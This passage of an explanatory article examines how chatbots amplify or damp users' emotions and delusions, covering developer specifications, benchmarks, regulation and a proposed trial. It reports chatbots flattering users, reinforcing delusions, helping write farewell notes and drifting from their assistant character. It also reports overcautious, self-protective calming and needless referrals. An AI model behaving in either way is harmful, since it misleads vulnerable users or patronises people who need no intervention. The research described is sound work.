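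### Why Anthropic prefers judgement

Anthropic has favoured judgement more openly. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its model to have, Askell and Carlsmith grant that rules make a model more predictable and harder to talk into behaving badly, and make violations easier to spot. But rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw, so the constitution uses them mainly where errors would be very serious or judgement is unreliable.

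Their second argument concerns training. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not serve the user, Claude might learn the rule, but it might also learn that it cares more about covering itself than meeting the person's needs. That lesson could then affect its behaviour in conversations that aren't about emotions.

If this is right, the harm from over-damping goes beyond an irritating phrase. A developer who rewards the model for telling the bereaved user to see a therapist may be teaching it to protect the company in other situations too. Askell and Carlsmith present the idea as Anthropic's current understanding and offer no experiment on emotional conversations to support it. They also insist that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe.

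Under the constitution, some reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude can give emotional support to someone who seeks it, while showing that it cares about their having other support too. A user who rehearses a difficult phone call with Claude every week may be glad of that reliance. The woman who seeks reassurance about her friends every evening might not endorse hers if she looked back over the month.

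The standard is attractive because it uses the person's own values, but Claude has to guess what they would think on reflection, usually from one side of a conversation. Failures are also harder to identify, because whether a model correctly judged what a stranger would endorse is a matter of opinion, while an auditor can check whether it mentioned a crisis line. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that relying on judgement makes a model somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate.

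A mixture of fixed rules and judgement seems best for the four messages. A fixed rule suits a mention of suicide, because a missed case can be fatal and the right first question is known. Judgement suits the messages about the grief, the deposit and the cat.

### OpenAI's reply about the aircraft

The most detailed example of the desired behaviour is the reply, mentioned earlier, to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. OpenAI published the reply on the same day as the 2025 Model Spec. The table breaks it into parts.

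| Part of the reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| "you're clearly scared and under a lot of stress" | Validates the fear |
| "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." | Denies the central belief |
| What the user sees "may still feel unusual or unexplained" | Leaves the sighting open |
| Stress can make normal things seem hostile | Reframes the experience |
| Name five things you can see, four you can touch and three you can hear, then breathe in for 4 seconds and out for 6 | Tries to lower arousal |
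| "You're paying very close attention." | Reassures, but also compliments the watchfulness |
| Suggests a friend, a doctor or the 988 crisis line | Brings in other people |
| Asks which part is the most frightening | Invites the user to continue |

The reply rightly acknowledges the fear first, then disagrees, then offers exercises, so the user doesn't have to wonder whether the chatbot believes in the thought-stealing. It disputes only what it has grounds to dispute, and doesn't question the plane, which the user may well have seen.

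It is also much blunter than the approved replies about newscasters, or than the clinical consensus against arguing with a delusion would suggest. The difference may be justified, since this user is begging for the experience to stop, and a clear denial answers that plea. But the 2025 rule doesn't specify when a model should deny a belief outright and when it should ask a curious question, so the model would have to infer this from the examples.

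The reply has other weaknesses. It runs to more than 350 words, with headings and lists, while the emergency psychiatrists of Project BETA recommend short sentences for agitated people. Its reassurance that the user isn't "crazy" introduces a word the user hadn't used in the message shown, the same mistake as reassuring someone that they are "not broken". It also includes no questions about sleep or whether the user has thought of doing anything about the aircraft. A shorter version might be, "You're terrified, and I'm glad you told me. Planes can't take your thoughts or put new ones in. Put your feet on the floor and breathe out slowly. Is anyone with you?"

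### Getting the behaviour into the model

Publishing a rule doesn't make a model follow it. For sensitive conversations, OpenAI begins by writing detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of such conversations and good and bad replies. More than 170 clinicians helped in 2025. Some wrote ideal responses to difficult prompts, while others analysed or rated the models' responses.

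A developer can use ideal responses as examples for the model to imitate, and a taxonomy as the marking scheme for reinforcement learning. Imitation teaches the model what a good reply looks like, but it also passes on the habits of the people who wrote the examples. If clinicians open most of their examples by thanking the user for sharing, the model may do the same when someone shares a recipe. Reinforcement learning can correct that, but only if the test conversations include plenty of people who are joking, writing fiction or justifiably angry, so that graders can mark down replies that treat them as if they were in crisis.

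A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, as OpenAI acknowledges. It might learn to disagree with users about the aircraft and newscasters in the examples but still agree with them about vans. OpenAI adds that no single method teaches everything in the Model Spec, because safety limits, personality and honesty about uncertainty fail in different ways.

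Routing avoids some of this by switching models instead of retraining one. OpenAI, for example, has moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This lets a company protect users of an older model quickly, but it depends on a detector, which will raise some false alarms. The user may also notice the change in voice, and someone who has just confided in a warm, familiar model could easily feel rejected by a formal reply from another.

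A system prompt is the quickest tool. OpenAI used one to limit the damage on the night it discovered the problem with GPT-4o. But a standing instruction to be calm applies to the cat's owner as well as the person watching the vans, unless the prompt changes with the user's state.

### Telling the model how delusional the user sounds

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that changes. The study simulated 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. A small OpenAI model read five of each person's posts and imitated that person in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and with small versions of Llama and Qwen. A comparison group of simulated users imitated people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering.

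A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled posts from the first set of communities. Without any intervention, the first group's scores rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three models, while the comparison group's fell slightly. Shimgekar and colleagues then repeated the first group's conversations, but before each reply they gave the model the score of the user's latest message and instructed it in the prompt to respond "accordingly". This time the scores fell by almost 0.02 per turn.

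The prompt gave no advice on how to use the score. In one example, a user believed that a website's moderators were secretly targeting them. Without the score, the model expressed alarm and asked whether the user had noticed other patterns. With the score, it acknowledged the worry, said it couldn't confirm what the moderators intended, and offered to explain how moderation works or help with an appeal. Apparently, the models could already write the better reply, and including the score was enough to produce it.

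The study doesn't show whether the score itself matters, because no group of models received a fixed warning, such as "this user may have delusions", without a score that changed at each turn. Mentioning delusion might account for most of the effect, in which case a developer wouldn't need to score every message. Shimgekar and colleagues also didn't report giving scores to the models talking to the comparison group, so the results don't show how often the prompt would make a chatbot suspicious of a novelist or a worried tenant.

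Shimgekar and colleagues also used simulated users, so their results are open to the same doubt as those of Dohnány and colleagues. If the chatbot starts explaining how to appeal against a moderator's decision and the simulated user replies about appeals, the score falls even though nobody's belief has changed. The researchers state that they measured language, not belief. In a check on 100 conversations, two people's judgements of whether delusional language was decreasing matched the experimental condition 88% of the time, so human readers could at least see the change in wording.

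Prompts may also become less effective as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's work on what it calls the Assistant Axis, published in January 2026, compared the internal activity of several open models as they played many different characters. The largest difference among the characters was how closely they resembled the usual helpful assistant. In simulated conversations, coding tasks kept the models close to that character, while emotional conversations resembling therapy and discussions of the AI's own nature tended to move them away from it. Models that had drifted were more likely to produce harmful replies, such as encouraging a user's delusions or acting as a romantic partner. Keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range reduced such replies.

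This suggests why a model might follow the specification in its first reply about the vans and abandon it by the fortieth. It also complicates the advice to be warm, because a model seems most likely to lose its usual character in the conversations where warmth matters most. A developer may need to keep checking the model's state as well as the user's.

### What the law requires

Under California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on January 1, 2026, an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must also publish details of the protocol. If they know that a user is a minor,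 they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

The law does not require a chatbot to calm anger, question a delusion or slow down someone who is manic. The person watching the vans could talk to a companion chatbot all night, and it would have to refer them to a crisis service only if they mentioned suicide or self-harm.

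China's internet regulator proposed a much broader duty in the December 2025 draft of its rules on human-like AI services. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

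The first of these duties is a threshold rule, and it has the weakness the four messages exposed. "Extreme emotions" plainly describes the person whose father died this morning, but may not describe someone who writes calmly that the vans are taking turns. The draft did let providers decide which measures were necessary, so a provider could respond to the bereaved user by asking what their father was like.

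## Measuring whether an assistant amplifies or damps

A provider that adopts such a rule still has to find out whether its model follows it and whether users are better off. If the furious employee talks to a chatbot for half an hour, a researcher could study the chatbot's replies, the course of the conversation, or how she is doing a week later.

The assistant's replies are the easiest to study, because people or models can rate thousands of them without contacting users. But these ratings don't measure how the replies affected the user. The course of the conversation is better evidence of an effect because it includes her messages. Even so, she may write more calmly because she is tired, and if she stops writing, she could be relieved or disgusted. Her later state matters most: how angry she still is, how sure she is of the plot, and whether she sent the email. But it is slow and expensive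 to measure, and it has many causes besides the chatbot, such as an apology from the manager.

### Estimating reply gain from chat logs

Reply gain relates one text to another, so a researcher can estimate it from logs alone. Raters score the intensity of every message and every reply from 0 to 10. They should see one text at a time, in random order, because a reply looks calmer to someone who has just read a furious message. The researcher then fits a straight line:

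reply intensity = c + g × message intensity

Suppose messages rated 2, 4, 6 and 8 get replies that average 3, 4, 5 and 6. The gain g, or slope, is 0.5, and the constant c is 2. The constant raises all replies equally, much as the warm versions did in the British trial. Because of it, messages rated 2 get replies that average 3, which is more intense than the messages, even though the gain is below 1.

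Random errors in rating the messages flatten the line. If they account for 30% of the variation in the message ratings, a true gain of 1 will look like 0.7. In the minimal model, a chatbot with a self-consistency of 0.5 was stable only below a gain of 0.75, so this error alone could make a runaway loop look safe. Averaging several raters' scores reduces the error. The researcher can also divide the measured slope by the share of the variation that isn't due to rating errors, which here gives 0.7 / 0.7 = 1.

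Earlier replies can push the estimate the other way. Late in a heated conversation, the user's message and the chatbot's previous reply are both likely to be intense, and a line fitted to the message alone counts the previous reply's influence as the message's. Adding the previous reply as a second predictor separates the gain from self-consistency, which was the largest influence in Mehta and colleagues' logs.

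Angry messages also tend to describe worse events, so a reply may be intense because of the event rather than the tone. To separate the two, a researcher can write calm, annoyed and furious versions of the employee's message with the same facts, and send each in a new chat. Raters can score the replies for endorsement as well as intensity. If the furious version gets more agreement about the manager's motives, the user's tone is affecting the chatbot's judgement of the facts.

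A single fitted line can also hide a threshold. A chatbot that matches users' intensity up to a rating of 7 and then abruptly tells them to breathe could have the same average slope as one that responds slightly less intensely throughout. Plotting the ratings before fitting anything is therefore worthwhile, as is fitting anger, grief and joy separately.

### Why a fall in intensity proves little

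People tend to follow very intense messages with milder ones, whatever the chatbot does. Suppose messages average 4 out of 10 for intensity and the correlation between one message and the next is 0.5. After a message at 9, the best prediction for the next is 4 + 0.5 × (9 − 4) = 6.5. This is regression to the mean. It happens because a very high score usually reflects a passing peak, or a rating that was too high, as well as the person's general state.

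Measuring whether a chatbot calms or amplifies anger requires a comparison group. If its angriest users fall from 9 to 7.5 on an anger scale, but similar users given a different reply fall to 6.5, the chatbot has amplified anger by a point relative to that reply. A before-and-after chart of the chatbot's users would show only a calming effect. Selecting unusually calm messages can also make a chatbot look inflammatory, because the next messages will tend to be more intense anyway.

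Selecting extreme conversations can also distort comparisons between models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed excerpts from the chats of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. At each point, a newer model read the real conversation so far and wrote the next reply. The original replies scored 86.2% in the delusional behaviour category. GPT-4o had written most of them, but it scored only 50.3% when rerun on the same excerpts.

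The researchers had expected a drop because they had picked the excerpts for showing harmful behaviour. The original chats may also have involved memory, hidden instructions or a different version of the model. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, about 71 points lower than the originals. About half of that improvement appeared when the old model tried again, so its second score, 50.3%, is a fairer baseline for GPT-5.4.

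### Watching the probabilities of emotion words

GAUGE, a system presented in *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025), tracks the probabilities a language model gives to a list of emotion words as it writes. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every token that could come next, so GAUGE can track emotion words even if the model never writes them.

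For each word, GAUGE averages the logarithm of its probability over the whole reply. These averages form a list of numbers, z. Park and colleagues had already used dialogues labelled safe or harmful to calculate a second list, λ, which describes the pattern typical of harmful replies. The risk score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

risk score = cos(λ, z) = (λ · z) / (‖λ‖ ‖z‖)

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is highest when the reply's pattern points in the same direction as the harmful one. The calculation adds 2% to 3% to the running time, so a developer could run it on every reply.

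GAUGE's accuracy is modest. On a set of labelled dialogues, it had an AUROC of 0.67, meaning it would rank a random harmful dialogue above a random safe one 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Llama-Guard, a widely used safety filter, reached 59%. On 299 harmful prompts designed around children, GAUGE let through 18, while Llama-Guard let through 291. But that test included only harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have had a perfect score.

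Park and colleagues warn that a sympathetic reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" might get a high risk score because it contains many negative words. They don't report how often this happens. If a developer used the score as a penalty in training, the model could learn to avoid naming sadness at all. A list of emotion words may also miss calm endorsement, such as Sarai telling Chail that his plan was "very wise".

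### Simulated users and their built-in assumptions

To test longer conversations, researchers usually have another language model play the user. In Paech's *Spiral-Bench*, the model Kimi K2 plays a "highly suggestible" seeker who talks to the chatbot under test. A third model counts protective behaviours, such as pushback and suggestions to seek help, and risky ones, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. At its launch in 2025, GPT-5 scored over 86 points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder.

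Those scores depend on the character that Kimi K2 plays. Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly with this seeker but quite well with the different simulated users in *AI induced psychosis* (Hua, 2025). Neither result is wrong, but neither shows how often the model replies badly to real people, because nobody knows how many people resemble the seeker or those simulated users.

Scripting the user's messages avoids that variation but requires a stronger assumption. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called psychosis-bench, which has 16 scenarios of 12 user messages each. The user starts out lonely, anxious or curious, develops a delusion and finally asks for help with something harmful. Eight models averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (amplifying it). The models suggested getting help in only 37% of the turns where Au Yeung and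 colleagues thought it appropriate, and they did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion.

The scripted user gets worse whatever the chatbot writes, so the test can't show whether a good reply would have changed the course of the conversation. The scale also favors one side of a clinical question, because a reply that neither confirms nor denies the delusion scores 1, for perpetuating it. OpenAI's approved reply to the calm user who thinks newscasters can read their thoughts asks a curious question, and would probably get that score.

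Other simulated users are designed to make the chatbot fail. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as mania or insecure attachment. Concerning behaviour by the chatbots increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. It was significantly lower with simulated healthy users who made the same kinds of request. Most such tests lack this comparison.

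But the simulated user could end a conversation as soon as it judged that the chatbot had failed. A conversation that stops at its worst reply will seem to have been getting steadily worse, so this rule may have exaggerated the increase. Human judgement was also an unreliable standard. When 27 clinicians rated exchanges for concerning behaviour, the correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange was only 0.41.

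Some researchers are trying to make simulated users more realistic. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test in which experts rate both the simulated conversations and the verdicts on them. The nonprofit Transluce adjusted its simulated users with anonymized patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in real chats, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

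*DelusionEval* goes further by using real people's messages, which let Moore and colleagues measure the effect of a long conversation history. When they added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in users who had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. But people wrote these messages in reply to the original chatbot, so this test can't show how they would have responded to a better reply either.

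### The app and the model behind it

Nearly all of these tests reach the model through an API, a connection for programmers. Most people use an app, which may add its own instructions and filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the app and the API by having research assistants paste a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, starting from 14 *Spiral-Bench* opening messages, with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the app and through the API.

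GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and reversed. In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, though it still flattered users nearly once per turn on average.

The two models also differed in when they suggested outside help. In the app, they did so about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the user's delusions continued. An average over the whole conversation would not show this difference.

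GPT-5's results through the API also reversed between August and October 2025, from roughly ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour to far more protective than harmful behaviour. A published score may therefore no longer apply to the current model.

In one conversation, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting, supposedly from an ambulance and then from the hospital. GPT-5 went along with the story. A real person would probably have stopped chatting, so the later turns of such a conversation reveal little about either the user or the model.

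### Developers' own scores

OpenAI published scores for its October 2025 update to GPT-5 on conversations it chose for their difficulty. An automated grader checked whether replies complied with the company's guides to good and bad behaviour. Separately, clinicians compared the updated model's replies with those of GPT-4o.

| Subject | Compliance, earlier GPT-5 | Compliance, updated GPT-5 | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
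|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

On the first subject, the automated scores imply that non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. Clinicians found a much smaller reduction, 39%, but the two figures have different starting points, so they don't contradict each other. If OpenAI picked some of the test conversations because the earlier model had failed on them, regression to the mean would account for part of the improvement.

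Chance could also account for much of the clinicians' 71% to 77% agreement. If they judged half of the replies desirable, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the actual rate would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With a more uneven split, it would be closer to chance. The 92% therefore means the model usually followed OpenAI's guides, and a given clinician might approve of noticeably fewer of its replies.

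Anthropic tests whether a model can recover in the middle of a conversation, as Mehta and colleagues recommended. A newer version of Claude continues real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had with older versions, as if it had written the earlier replies. In results from late 2025, the older Claude Opus 4.1 replied appropriately in 36% of these conversations, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Opus 4.5.

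Recovery from sycophancy was much rarer. On a similar test, Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not limit this test to conversations in which the older model had behaved badly, so some may have needed no correction. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasized pushback, which users in testing sometimes found excessive. It reduced that tendency in Opus, a change that would look like a step backward if judged by this score alone.

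### Noticing a crisis and acting on it

Chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources, as Nix (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, an October 9 TIME article on new research. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published that month, measured a similar gap in 25 models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a checklist for each. Three models then judged whether the chatbot's final reply met each item.

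In 35.3% of the conversations where a chatbot met every item about recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one about directing the user to help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that the chatbot still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It offered none at any point in the other 5.5%, which corresponds to roughly 2% of the conversations in which the chatbot recognized the crisis. More often, the advice was generic or incomplete, or the chatbot gave it in an earlier reply but left it out of the last one.

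The typical model met 98.2% of the items on not moralizing but only 46.0% of those on de-escalation. The best model met 74.6% of the de-escalation items, so current models can do much better than most do. The models did no better when users were closer to acting on their thoughts.

Rein and colleagues then showed most of the models one of their own replies that had failed an item, beside a reply that met it. The models could usually tell which reply met the item when they were given it, but without it they usually chose their own reply as the better message. The experiment can't show whether the models have poor standards or some of the clinicians' items are less important than they look.

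Longer replies also tend to score higher. The top model's typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the models as a group, and adjusting the scores for length moved it from first place to seventh. A long reply has more room for a safety plan, but a person in crisis may not read all of it.

Other research in 2026 found similar strengths and weaknesses. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found leading models far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But many of the leading models recommended support and helped write a farewell note in the same reply. Any single score for such a reply would be misleading. In tests by the company Mpathic, models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

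### Tests that reward too much calming

Most of these tests penalize a chatbot for amplifying emotions but do little to penalize it for damping them too much. *Spiral-Bench* counts de-escalation and suggestions to seek help as protective, and has no category for offering them to someone who doesn't need them. In *psychosis-bench*, the judge ignores safety advice in the first half of each conversation, so a chatbot could tell a lonely user to see a psychiatrist after the first message without lowering its score. *DistressBench* does penalize moralizing, but every user in it is in some distress.

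Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 crisis conversations. One model tries to calm every user and recommends professional help every time, so it scores 100%. The other does this only when it detects signs of a crisis, misses five and scores 95%. A developer who trains towards the higher score will get a model that tries to calm all users and refers them to professionals, whether or not they need it.

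If the developer then adds 100 conversations with people who are joking, grieving normally or justifiably angry, and counts needless calming as a failure, the first model's score falls to 50%. The second still scores 95% if it intervenes needlessly in five of the new conversations. The five missed crises may well matter more than the five needless interventions, so the developer also has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

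The best additions would be conversations that closely resemble the crisis conversations but call for different responses. One pair could be the terrified user who thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts and a novelist writing that character. Another could be Chail's stated plan and the employee's "I could kill her". A model has to use the facts that distinguish the two conversations to do well on both, so always reassuring or always agreeing won't be enough.

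Refusal rates measure only part of the problem. Anthropic reports that its late-2025 models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide or self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. That rate is reassuringly low, but a model could answer every such question and still begin by praising a researcher's courage in reaching out. Anthropic's tests of longer conversations do check whether Claude offers resources without being overbearing.

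Silence is an extreme form of over-damping, and a test that checks only for harmful text would count it as safe. One model that Rein and colleagues tested returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations with an escalating pattern but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide, so agitated users were the most likely to get no answer.

### An experiment with ordinary users

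None of these tests shows what happens to people afterwards. Researchers could find out without giving anyone a chatbot that feeds delusions. They could recruit adults who already talk to chatbots about everyday troubles, leave out anyone with recent psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and randomly assign the rest to one of three groups for six weeks:

- **Matching.** The chatbot's wording is about as intense as the user's.
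- **Cooler.** The chatbot acknowledges the feeling in milder words.
- **Diary.** Participants write about their troubles privately and get no reply.

Both chatbots would agree with users only as far as the evidence allows and would handle emergencies the same way, so that only the intensity of their replies differs. Participants would know that styles vary but not which one they had. Each person would keep the same style throughout, because a reply can affect conversations days later. An independent board would stop the trial if one group did clearly worse.

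Researchers could test endorsement separately by comparing a popular chatbot with a version of it that endorses less. No participant would then get a more sycophantic chatbot than they might have used anyway.

Participants would separately rate their mood and their conviction before a conversation, just after it, the next morning and a week later. The employee might report anger of 8 out of 10 and be 70% sure that her manager wants her gone. Researchers would also ask what she did, such as whether she sent the email, slept or talked to a friend. To detect over-damping, they would ask whether she felt patronized and whether she had given up a complaint that she still considers justified. They should also follow people who drop out, since some will do so because the chatbot upset them.

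Suppose that everyone starts with an anger rating of 8 and that a week later the average is 5 in the matching group, 4 in the cooler group and 4.5 in the diary group. All three groups have calmed down, but compared with the diary, matching has amplified anger by half a point and the cooler style has damped it by half a point. If the cooler group also dropped more justified complaints, the cooler style would also have done some harm.

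Detecting small effects requires many participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 1,570 people, or roughly 4,700 in total for three groups. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many. Even the larger trial would reveal little about the rarest harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 4,700 users would include about three such people in a given week, and this trial would have tried to exclude them.
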